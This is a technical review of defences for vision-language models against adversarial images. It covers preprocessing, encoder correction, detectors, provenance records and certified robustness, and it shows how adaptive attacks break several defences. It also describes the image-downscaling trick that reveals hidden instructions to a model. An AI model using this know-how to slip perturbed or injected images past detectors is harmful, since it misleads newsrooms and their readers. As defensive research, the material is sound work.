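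Xu and colleagues tested PDA mainly on LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 2/255. On VQA v2, PDA raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 75.4%, while FARE reached 70.3%. Accuracy on clean images was 87.1% with PDA and 86.2% without. Captioning improved much less. On a measure of similarity to the correct caption, the attacked model scored 0.753 without a defence, 0.774 with PDA and 0.806 with FARE. The undefended model scored 0.858 on clean images.

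Simple filters did surprisingly well in the same experiment. JPEG compression alone raised accuracy on VQA v2 to 68%, random alterations of the image raised it to 70%, and combining these alterations with PDA raised it to 80%. Since JPEG compression is easy to break as a defence, its success suggests that the attack was weak. The attack also seems weak because undefended accuracy fell only from 45% to 39% when the budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, whereas Malik and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a LLaVA-1.5 model of the same size to zero at 8/255.

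Xu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks that averaged over PDA's rephrasings and sub-questions. PDA's accuracy on VQA v2 was between 70% and 74% under these attacks, compared with 75% under the ordinary attack. They take this as evidence that PDA doesn't rely on the attacker being unaware of it, but such a small drop is a warning sign by the rule in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Averaging over rephrasings and sub-questions together was also less effective than averaging over sub-questions alone, which suggests that the attack's search was incomplete.

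A more basic reason to doubt PDA is that all 15 answers rely on the same encoder, so they can all be wrong in the same way, and voting would not correct the mistake. Nie and colleagues sharply reduced the accuracy of commercial models without tailoring their perturbations to the questions, so rewording a question may not defeat such an attack. PDA has not been tested against a transfer attack that strong. Xu and colleagues did test it on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with adversarial images computed on LLaVA, and it raised accuracy on VQA v2 by 6 to 10 points. But undefended accuracy was already between 76% and 82%, so the attack may have done little damage. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to defence, since PDA raised LLaVA's accuracy on one set of clean images from 62.5% to 75.8%.

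The full method took 15.5 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 4.5 seconds without it. That is acceptable when a verification desk is checking a single picture. For an archive of 60 million photographs, the extra 11 seconds per image would add about 21 years of processing on that card. A lighter version, which only rephrases and votes, took 5.5 seconds, but it needs a fixed set of possible answers.

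### Correcting the encoder's output

Another group of methods leaves the picture and the question alone and corrects the vector that the encoder produces. The newest of them with a published adaptive test is described by Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*. It makes 63 altered copies of a picture by cropping, flipping and recolouring it, and encodes all 64 versions. It then subtracts the original's vector $f_0$ from those of the copies and finds the few directions, collected in a matrix $V_m$, that account for 90% of the differences. All the vectors receive the same shift along these directions:

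$$\tilde{f}_i = \frac{f_i + V_m \alpha}{\| f_i + V_m \alpha \|_2}.$$

The method chooses $\alpha$ to make CLIP's prediction of the picture's category more confident, giving more weight to copies whose vectors agree with one another. For one common CLIP encoder, it needs fewer than two directions on average for an attacked picture, so the calculation is fast. In a test on an older and smaller type of encoder, the full method took 0.38 seconds per image with 64 copies and 0.05 seconds with eight. However, a confident prediction can still be wrong. The method also needs a list of categories to choose from, so a newsroom could use it for archive tags but not directly for captions.

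T-VSS raised CLIP's average accuracy on eight datasets from 0% to 45.8% at 4/255 against attackers unaware of the defence, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by only one point. Jang and colleagues then ran an attack through the entire defence, including its random alterations, a test that many such papers omit. Su and Balogh (2025) did the same in *ATAC* for their own method, which estimates a correction from one flip and four rotations of the picture. They also re-tested TTC, a defence from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) that perturbs the picture again to push its vector away from the false position. The table shows the accuracy that remained under these attacks.

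| Defence | Test | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | Average of six datasets | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| TTC | Average of six datasets | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| R-TPT | Flowers | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| TTP | Flowers | 47.2% | 0.9% |
| T-VSS | Flowers | 50.6% | 4.0% |
| R-TPT | Textures | 32.8% | 2.1% |
| TTP | Textures | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| T-VSS | Textures | 37.4% | 7.2% |

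R-TPT and TTP are earlier methods that adjust CLIP's text prompts or the padding around the picture. T-VSS kept more of its accuracy on the older encoder, 40.1% on flowers and 26.7% on textures, but the main tests on that encoder used an attack budget of only 1/255. Even the low figures may be too high, since Jang and colleagues sampled the random alterations only once per attack step. Su and Balogh point out that the adaptive attack on ATAC takes over four times as long as the one on TTC, but it still takes only 0.65 seconds per image, which is too short to deter an attacker.

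ATAC's first results contained the signs that Athalye and colleagues describe. Across 13 datasets, it was more accurate on attacked pictures (80.9%) than on clean ones (60.2%). On six datasets, raising the attack budget from 4/255 to half the full colour range increased its accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7%. Su and Balogh found that this happens because an untargeted attack pushes the vector directly away from the correct category, so the defence can infer where it came from. A targeted attack reveals less about the vector's origin, and ATAC's accuracy under one such attack was 35.4%. Newsrooms also have more reason to fear targeted attacks.

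Comparisons with adversarial training can also be distorted when the attacker is unaware of the defence. Jang and colleagues report that a TeCoA encoder scored 32.2% under attack in one comparison and 12.3% in another, with the same datasets, budget and clean accuracy. The images in the first comparison were probably designed to attack the original CLIP, and those in the second to attack the TeCoA encoder itself. In the first comparison, T-VSS on standard CLIP appears slightly better than FARE, at 41.0% against 40.2%, but neither faced an attack designed for it.

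Input preprocessing can work together with a robust encoder. Adding T-VSS to the TeCoA encoder raised its accuracy from 12.3% to 22.0% against attackers unaware of T-VSS, but lowered clean accuracy from 33.4% to 30.9%. If an attacker discovers T-VSS and adapts to it, the robust encoder still provides some protection, whereas standard CLIP would provide almost none.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing methods degrade sharply as attacks grow stronger, because they apply a correction of fixed strength. It proposes setting the strength for each picture according to how the picture's vector reacts to weak and strong noise. The reported gains are substantial, but ATAC's gains were also substantial until its developers tested it against an adaptive attack.

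### When resizing changes the picture

Preprocessing can also create a weakness. Most services shrink large photographs before passing them to the model, to save computation. Reducing a picture from 4,000 × 3,000 pixels to 1,000 × 750 leaves one pixel for every 16. If the software keeps one of the original 16, about 6% of the original pixels determine everything the model receives. Smoother methods use more of the original pixels but may still give some much more weight than others.

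A person sees every pixel of the full-size picture, but the model receives a shrunken version that depends mostly on a few of them. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that attackers can exploit this difference in commercial AI products. Its test images looked harmless at full size, but written instructions appeared once the service shrank them, and the model read the text correctly.

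Averaging all 16 pixels equally removes the extra influence of the favoured ones, but a newsroom often doesn't control how a commercial service resizes its pictures. The newsroom can shrink them itself, with a method it chooses, to a size the service accepts without further changes. Whoever checks the model's answer should then look at the smaller version, because the original may not show what was in the image the model received.

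## Experiments on detecting attacks and monitoring outputs

Some altered images will get past both a robust encoder and a filter, so a service also needs a way to detect them. It can look for unusual signals in the image or in the encoder's response to it. It can also alter the image slightly and see whether the description changes, compare the description with one from another model, or use a second system to check the description against the image. Usage logs can reveal patterns across many images, and editors can check individual captions.

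Several detectors published in 2026 caught more than 90% of attacked images in their developers' main tests. Some did much worse against attackers who knew about them, and the rest have not been properly tested against such attackers. If only one image in 10,000 is attacked, even a good detector may raise about a hundred false alarms for each attack it catches.

### Signs inside the encoder

An attacked image can look normal to a person and still produce an unusual response in the encoder. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measures this response with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. CLIP gives each phrase a score for how well it matches the image. The detector turns these scores into 43 numbers that describe, for example, whether related phrases get similar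 scores and how much the scores change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked.

The tests used three collections of small images sorted into categories. The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The detector scored between 91% and 99.95% on the kind of attack it was trained on, and at least 90% on other kinds. A newsroom can't work out from these scores how many alarms to expect. For one collection and one attack, the paper also reports that the detector caught 92.85% of attacked images while flagging 5% of clean ones.

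When the attack was adapted to the detector, the average score fell to 79.3% on one collection and 83.8% on another. Four older detectors scored lower, at 65% to 75%. A score of 80% still means that in one comparison out of five, the detector rates the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one. A stronger attack might lower the score further. All the tests concerned CLIP's choice of category rather than captions.

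*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector called SAEgis, which works inside a complete multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the model's internal vectors using a few features from a long list, in this case 64 out of 32,768 at a time. The researchers selected the 256 features that responded more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones. SAEgis then counts how many of them a new image activates, averaged over its tokens:

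$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{i=1}^{256} \mathbf{1}\big[a_{i,t}(x) > 0\big].$$

$T$ is the set of image tokens and $a_{i,t}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 2% of a sample of clean images exceeded it.

Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The attacks included M-Attack and the earlier attack by Jia's group. The best version of SAEgis, which combines three layers of the model, caught 91% to 100% of attacked images when the test images came from the same collection as those used to set it up. The published figures imply 0 to 5 false alarms per 100 clean images.

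On a different image collection, the detector still caught 90% to 100% of attacked images, but false alarms were much more common in some tests. After the researchers set it up on medical images, it flagged about 22% of ordinary pictures in one test, 11 times the intended rate. A simpler detector, which compared the model's internal vectors with averages for clean and attacked images, flagged every clean picture in a similar test.

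The 2% target therefore holds only while new pictures resemble the sample used to set the threshold. This suits news poorly, because a flood or a war can change the incoming pictures within hours. The paper also reports no tests against attacks designed to evade SAEgis, so the high detection rates provide little evidence of how well it would detect an attacker who knows how it works.

A newsroom can't install SAEgis in a closed commercial model. It could run Qwen2.5-VL separately to filter incoming pictures, but it would have to test whether the filter catches attacks that work on the commercial model.

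### Comparing altered copies

Altering an image often stops a perturbation from working, so a description that changes easily is a warning sign. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) makes ten copies of each picture by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking it. If the encoder's vectors for the copies stay close to the original's, the system accepts the picture. Otherwise, the model captions the original and all ten copies. If the captions differ too much, a separate language model writes a new caption from what most of them have in common.

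In tests with three open models on 1,000 COCO photographs, VALD caught between 91.2% and 99.9% of attacked images, depending on the model and attack, and flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. It also repaired captions. Under one attack, the similarity between LLaVA-1.5's captions and the correct ones rose from 0.268 to 0.716 after repair, almost matching the score of 0.722 for clean pictures. Processing a picture took 1.8 seconds without any defence, 1.9 seconds when VALD accepted it immediately, and 22.9 seconds when it went through every stage.

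M-Attack computes its perturbation on randomly cropped versions of the picture, which prepares it for a defence based on cropping. When Kadvil and colleagues used only cropping as the defence, the similarity score under M-Attack was 0.359, the same as without a defence. With the full mixture of alterations, it was 0.673. The mixture helps against an attack prepared for cropping, but none of the three attacks was prepared for the whole mixture.

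Agreement between copies can also be misleading. Kadvil and colleagues describe a noisy picture of two motorcycles in which the model wrongly detected a third in most of the copies, so the final caption described three. The number of vehicles or people in a picture may be the detail a newsroom most needs to get right.

### Asking a second model

Another approach is to have several models describe an image and look for disagreement. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MirrorCheck* with five models, on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The models' vote classified only 57% to 70% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Using CLIP to check whether the caption matched the image was even less accurate, at 51% to 62%. If the attacker computed the perturbation on CLIP or a similar encoder, CLIP may well score the false caption as a match.

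MirrorCheck detects attacks by using an image generator to draw a new picture from the caption and several encoders to compare it with the original. If the caption describes a kitchen and the original shows a street, the two pictures should differ clearly. The version with randomly chosen generators and encoders was correct between 67% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and attack. It took about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with a faster and slightly less accurate setting.

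The method is better suited to finding a wrong subject than a wrong detail. If a caption names the wrong minister at a podium, the generated picture will probably also show a politician at a podium, and it may look similar enough to the original image for the caption to pass.

Fares and colleagues also tested MirrorCheck against an adaptive attack, and its accuracy was above 98% with seven or more encoders. However, the test used only ten pairs of images and targets. Even if the detector had missed none of ten independent attacks, a true miss rate of about one in four would remain plausible. The adaptive attack was also probably too weak, because accuracy on the same model was lower, at about 91% to 92%, under an ordinary transfer attack.

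A claim-by-claim check could give an editor more useful information than a general suspicion score, because a specific warning, such as one that the number of people is in doubt, is easier to act on. PDA, Xu and colleagues' question-rephrasing method, breaks a caption into claims about the main subject, the number of subjects, a key object, their relationship and the scene. It then checks each claim by querying a model that takes the picture as input. But the model's answers are still based on the altered picture, so they may confirm the mistake.

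Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025) tested agreement between models more thoroughly in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*. In their system, Multi-Shield, an image classifier and CLIP each choose a category, and the system gives no answer if they disagree. They tested four adversarially trained classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation limit of 8/255. When the attack targeted only the classifier, the system avoided a wrong answer on 88% to 89% of the attacked pictures. When it targeted both models, this fell to between 17% and 33%.

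Multi-Shield abstained on fewer than 5% of pictures under the second attack, so it usually gave a wrong answer that both models agreed on. It also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 7 to 8 percentage points because the models sometimes disagreed even without an attack.

Older detectors have failed more completely. Villani and colleagues retested one on an ordinary classifier. It helped the system avoid mistakes on 96.1% of attacked images when the attacker ignored the detector, but on none when the attacker accounted for it.

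### Rare attacks and false alarms

SAEgis and MirrorCheck faced tests in which half the images were attacked. In a newsroom, nearly all of them are clean, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a service receives a million images a day and 100 of them are attacked. A detector that catches 95% of attacked images and falsely flags 1% of clean ones raises 95 true alarms and

$$0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999$$

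false ones. Five attacked images pass unnoticed. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The problem is well known in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions, and says that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

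A detector's precision can drop sharply from one collection to another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector averaged 95.5% precision on two collections in which most cases were genuine. The same detector's precision was 18.3% on a third collection, where about one case in ten was genuine. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the share of attacked images in the test.

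Combining detectors can increase the share of alerts that are false. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined detectors of AI-generated images, but the same arithmetic applies to detecting attacks. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of a combined system's, because the combined system flagged genuine images 9.4 times as often.

The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates and for a smaller set of pictures. The detector catches 95% of attacks in every row. The last row assumes that 20 of the day's 100 attacked images are among 2,000 pictures from unknown senders that editors want to publish.

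| Pictures checked | Attacked | Clean pictures flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 19 | 20 | 49% |

Checking every alarm by hand is unrealistic in most of these cases. At two minutes each, 10,094 alarms would take 336 hours of work a day, or 42 eight-hour shifts. Blocking all the flagged pictures would require no staff, but it would remove about 10,000 genuine pictures to stop 95 attacks. It would also let an attacker suppress a real photograph by altering it just enough to trigger the alarm.

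A newsroom can do better by checking fewer pictures, as in the last row. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for fraud detection, where a system might check calls only before a large transfer. A newsroom could similarly check only pictures from unknown senders that are about to support a published claim. A verification desk can manage about 39 alarms a day. The other 80 attacked images remain in the archive or the moderation queue, where the newsroom still has to accept some mistakes or find a less demanding check.

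For the rest, an alarm can trigger a mild response, such as leaving the picture in the archive without automatic tags or sending it to a slower detector. VALD's full process takes about 23 seconds per picture, so three graphics cards could handle 10,094 alarms in a day. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true and 100 false alarms would remain. But if both detectors react to grain or heavy compression, many clean pictures would trigger both.

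A detector can also be set to raise fewer false alarms, but it then usually misses more attacks, and very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. Each SAEgis test used 100 clean images, so one false alarm gives a measured rate of 1%. A newsroom would need to test about 30,000 of its own clean images without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%.

### When two defences fail together

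Layering defences sounds like an obvious way to stop more attacks. Suppose a robust encoder and a detector each stop 80% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$$

get through. If they fail on exactly the same images, 20% get through and the second defence adds nothing. Between these cases, the result depends on the correlation $\rho$ between their failures:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.04 + 0.16\,\rho .$$

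With a correlation of 0.5, 12% of attacks get through, three times as many as if the failures were independent. A vendor that multiplies two failure rates without measuring the overlap assumes that $\rho = 0$.

Shared encoders make this assumption doubtful. Many multimodal models use CLIP or SigLIP, and the detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far takes CLIP-style vectors as input. In MirrorCheck's adaptive test, all ten comparison encoders were versions of CLIP. Buying the captioning model and the detector from different companies won't help much if both use the same public encoder. Even separately trained encoders learn similar features, which is why transfer attacks work.

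In the August 2026 tests by Jia and colleagues, the published failure rates imply that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both failed on between 37% and 61% of image pairs. If their failures were independent, the overlap would be about 46%. Finding the true overlap would require comparing the results pair by pair.

Even a measured overlap between two defences' failures applies only to the attack tested. With Multi-Shield, the two models rarely failed together until the attack targeted both, after which they usually did. An informed attacker searches for an image on which both defences fail rather than trying images at random.

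Checks that use different information should be less likely to miss the same attacks. A verification desk can call the photographer, ask for neighbouring frames from the same camera, or compare a claimed location with satellite images. Perturbing an image's pixels does not change what the photographer says on the phone. These checks take time and can fail for other reasons, but they are a more convincing second layer than another encoder.

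### What a signed record establishes

Provenance records also use information from outside the encoder. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity publishes the main standard, C2PA. A camera or editing program can record when and how it made a picture and which edits followed. It then computes a hash, a short code derived from the image data, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. A newsroom can compute the hash again and check the signature. If anyone has changed the protected image data after signing, the hashes won't match.

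A valid record shows who signed the file (as far as the certificate can be trusted), what the signer claimed about it, and that the image data has not changed since. This helps against some attacks, such as a third party adding a perturbation to a staff photographer's picture on its way to the picture desk. If the camera signed the picture, the change would invalidate the record.

A valid signature doesn't establish that a model will read the picture correctly. A hostile source can add the perturbation first and sign the result with their own software. The record might list an edit, but the records of harmless pictures also list edits, such as cropping or brightening. A camera will also sign an unaltered photograph of a wall with an adversarial patch stuck to it. And a model can misread a signed picture that nobody has altered, because the signature doesn't verify the encoder.

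A missing record is weak evidence of an attack, since many cameras don't write one and many platforms remove it. Newsrooms can still use the records to sort pictures. Pictures signed by known staff cameras could skip some checks, leaving more time for files from strangers. Newsrooms have to check the record against the original file, because shrinking or compressing a picture also changes the image data.

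### Logs and editors

Usage logs are most useful after someone has discovered an attack. A newsroom should keep the original file, the exact version it sent to the model, the model's name and version, the answer and the sender's account. It can then find other pictures from the same sender, run a new detector on old files and correct archive tags. Logs can also show patterns that are visible only across several pictures. Parekh's universal patch, for example, places the same squares of noise in every image, so a search for repeated squares might find a whole campaign. But logs won't show an attacker preparing a transfer attack, because that requires no queries to the newsroom's model.

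Editors remain the main safeguard in almost every newsroom, but there is little evidence that they catch plausible but wrong captions. None of the detector studies above gave editors attacked pictures with fluent false captions and counted how many they noticed. The closest result comes from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, whose three human judges agreed well with GPT-4o on whether an attack had succeeded. Those judges knew they were looking for attacks, while an editor working through a queue on deadline usually has no such warning.

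Whether editors catch an error will depend on what kind it is. They are more likely to miss a third motorcycle in the caption than an absurd subject, and the picture may not show whether the caption gives the right minister, place or date.

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets seldom appear. An editor who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

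For the most important pictures, an editor could write a short description before reading the model's version and then compare the two. This takes longer, but it prevents the model's wording from influencing the editor's first look at the picture. Newsrooms can also measure how many errors editors catch by adding known false captions to the review queue and removing any they miss before publication. If editors catch 80 out of 100, their true detection rate for captions of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted captions should include wrong numbers, names and places, since a test using only absurd captions would make the review seem much more effective than it is.

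## What mathematical guarantees cover

So far, the evidence for each defence has been only as good as the strongest attack tried on it. A certificate avoids this problem by guaranteeing mathematically that no change up to a stated size will alter the model's answer, whatever the attack. Researchers can now certify image labels and some yes-or-no decisions by multimodal models. But most of the certified changes are smaller than those used in the caption attacks, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't certify complete free-form captions.

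### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is the main certification method that works on large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much it guarantees. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image $x$, classifies each copy with an ordinary classifier $f$, and returns the most common label:

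$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier $g$ then gives the same label to every image closer to $x$ than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

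$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$. The distance is the length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

The proof rests on overlap. If the perturbation is short compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered image look much like those of the original, so the vote can't change much. With two labels, the winning share is still at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Take $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. A perturbation of length 0.25 leaves at least 91% of the vote, and one of length 0.5 leaves at least 63%. The majority is no longer certain at

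$$R = 0.125 \times (2.33 + 2.33) \approx 0.58.$$

Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by 1/255 gives a length of

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.52.$$

This certificate therefore doesn't cover even the smallest budget in the caption attacks. A budget of 4/255 allows a perturbation of length 6.1, and the 16/255 budget common in attacks on commercial models allows a length of 24.3.

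Drawing more copies would increase the certified radius very slowly. Even if every sampled copy gets the same label, a few unsampled ones might get a different label, so the radius stays finite. By Cohen and colleagues' formula for this best case, certifying a radius of 1.52 at this noise level would take about 12 billion copies. Certifying the same radius with more noise needs fewer copies, but the noise hides more of the picture. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet results at each radius.

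| Certified radius | Equal change to every value of a 224 × 224 image | Images certified with the correct label | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 12% | 44% |

At a budget of 1/255, the best of these classifiers can therefore guarantee the right label for between 19% and 37% of images. Certifying a label is easier than certifying a caption would be, because each image needed only one of 1,000 labels.

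Certifying one image took 110 seconds, with 100,000 noisy copies. Answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then gave no answer for 12% of clean images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause the same failure by pushing the vote towards a tie. The certificate rules out a different label within the radius, but not a refusal, which may be enough to keep a photograph out of an archive search.

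The same 1/255 change has a greater length in a larger image, about 6.1 at 896 × 896 pixels. This does not necessarily make larger images harder to certify, because Cohen and colleagues point out that they remain recognisable under stronger noise, which allows larger certified radii.

### Which captions count as the same

A vote over noisy copies of an input can certify an answer only if enough of the copies produce the same one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a model could write about $10^{90}$ different 20-token captions. If each caption counts as a separate label, almost every noisy copy may produce a different one, and nothing can be certified.

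Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a second language model as a judge. It compares each new answer with the earlier ones and adds a vote if the meaning is the same. For answers with only two possible meanings, they also correct for the judge's mistakes. If the judge is wrong at a rate $e$ below one half, and $q$ is the vote share it reports, the true share is

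$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

When $q$ is above 50%, $p$ is at least as large, so relying on $q$ is safe. The correction assumes the judge errs equally often in both directions. It does not help with a judge that consistently ignores a detail the newsroom cares about.

Suppose that 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph produce a caption about a minister at a podium, but only 60% name the same minister. If the judge ignores names, the certified radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ is 0.58. If it treats different names as different answers, $p_A$ is 0.60, $p_B$ is at most 0.40, and the guaranteed radius is 0.06. A vendor could truthfully advertise a radius of 0.58, even though a change to the image within that radius might still change the minister's name in the caption.

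Seferis and colleagues tested the simpler two-class case by certifying whether LLaVA 1.6 kept refusing harmful requests when the image changed. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1,000 copies, certification took about 38 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards. With 100 copies, it took 2.8 seconds, but the radius was only about 60% as large. Even if all 1,000 answers agree, the formula for $R$ limits the radius to about 1.2.

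Another approach certifies the encoder instead of the text. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the encoder's vectors over noisy copies and guarantee that the result stays similar to the vector of the clean image:

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x+\delta), f(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big) - 1 .$$

Here $f$ is the original encoder, $\hat f$ is the averaged encoder, and $S = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the average cosine similarity between the noisy and clean vectors. For example, if $\bar c = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation of length 0.25 can't lower the similarity below about 0.75.

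This bound also guarantees the choice when a system picks the label or caption whose vector is closest to the image's. With a trained denoiser in front of the encoder and 10,000 copies per image, the average radius for choosing among 50 ImageNet categories was 0.82 for CLIP and 1.14 for SigLIP 2. For finding the matching caption on COCO, it was 0.04 to 0.10 for CLIP and 0.10 to 0.14 for SigLIP 2, depending on the noise. Many COCO captions describe similar scenes, so a small change in the image's vector can bring it closer to the wrong caption. This task resembles searching a photo archive in plain language. If every value in a 224 × 224 image changed by the same amount, the guarantee would cover changes of less than a tenth of 1/255 per value.

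Xia and colleagues also put their smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5, with only eight noisy copies. Under M-Attack at 16/255, the share of 100 images captioned correctly rose from 1% to 63%. This experimental result is promising, but no certificate covers it. The attacker had access to the encoder and denoiser, but the attacks kept their original settings. The defence might do less well against an attack that averages over the noise at every step.

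In moderation, one person may control both the image and the text of a post, and each can be harmless without the other. Separate certificates for the image and the text don't guarantee that a classifier will withstand changes to both. Suppose a classifier flags a post with 80% of the votes. Changing only the image or only the text might lower this to 55%, which is still a majority, so each certificate would hold. Changing both might lower it to 30%, and the post would no longer be flagged.

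Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate for changes to both image and text. They tested it on LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier, using memes that were unsafe only when image and text appeared together. Among 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token. The certificate covered about three appended tokens on average, but the average fell to 0.33 when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text.

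The radius of 3.76 looks far better than the others, but it depends on an unusual voting rule. The system flags a post if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, instead of requiring a majority. For changes to the image alone, with $\sigma = 1$, a post that looks unsafe in half its copies gets a radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under majority voting. The low threshold makes sense if missing an unsafe post is much worse than a false alarm, but a publisher would have to count the false alarms on its own readers' posts.

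Certification took about 500 seconds per post on a high-end processor, so a service with a million posts a day would need nearly 5,800 such processors. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified only smaller changes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certificates best suit single perception components, and that it remains difficult to certify how a model combines image and text and then writes its answer.

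### Whether the difficulty is built in

Better methods may enlarge these radii, but some theorems suggest that robustness involves unavoidable trade-offs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a trade-off with accuracy for an artificial task with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each example has one strong clue, which equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ faint clues, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation 1.

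With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = 0.03$, a single faint clue points to the right class only 51% of the time. The average of the faint clues does so more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on them. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can reverse the faint ones, making this classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong clue barely moves, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

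In this setting, no classifier can be both nearly perfect on clean examples and highly accurate on attacked ones. After the attack, an example whose strong clue is right looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose strong clue is wrong. The first kind is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common as the second, so a classifier that is wrong on a share $\delta$ of clean examples can be right on at most $19\delta$ of attacked ones. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data.

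The theorem assumes that no clue is both highly accurate and hard to manipulate, which may be false for photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that pictures from different classes in four real image datasets lie much further apart than the usual perturbation budgets, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists in principle for those datasets. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even if a robust solution exists, a model may still depend on fragile clues and would then lose accuracy when robust training removes them.

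Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a simple data model, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. They found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets.

As a rough illustration, suppose that limited data leave a random error of 0.01 in each of the earlier linear classifier's 150,528 weights. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 1/255 can choose the changes so that the effects of these errors add up, moving the score by 5.9. If the errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, reducing that shift tenfold takes 100 times as much data.

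The extra data may be easier to find than the theorem first suggests, because some of it can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into two parts, one for wrong answers on clean images and one for answers that change under attack. Measuring the second part needs no labels, so unlabelled images can help reduce it. Encoders adversarially pretrained on web data perform well, which fits this argument. They also lose little performance on clean captions, which suggests that the trade-off is milder in practice than in the artificial task.

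However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that more training data can lower an adversarially trained model's accuracy on clean images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that even if a robust classifier exists, there may not be enough data to learn it, including when ordinary training reaches perfect accuracy on clean inputs.

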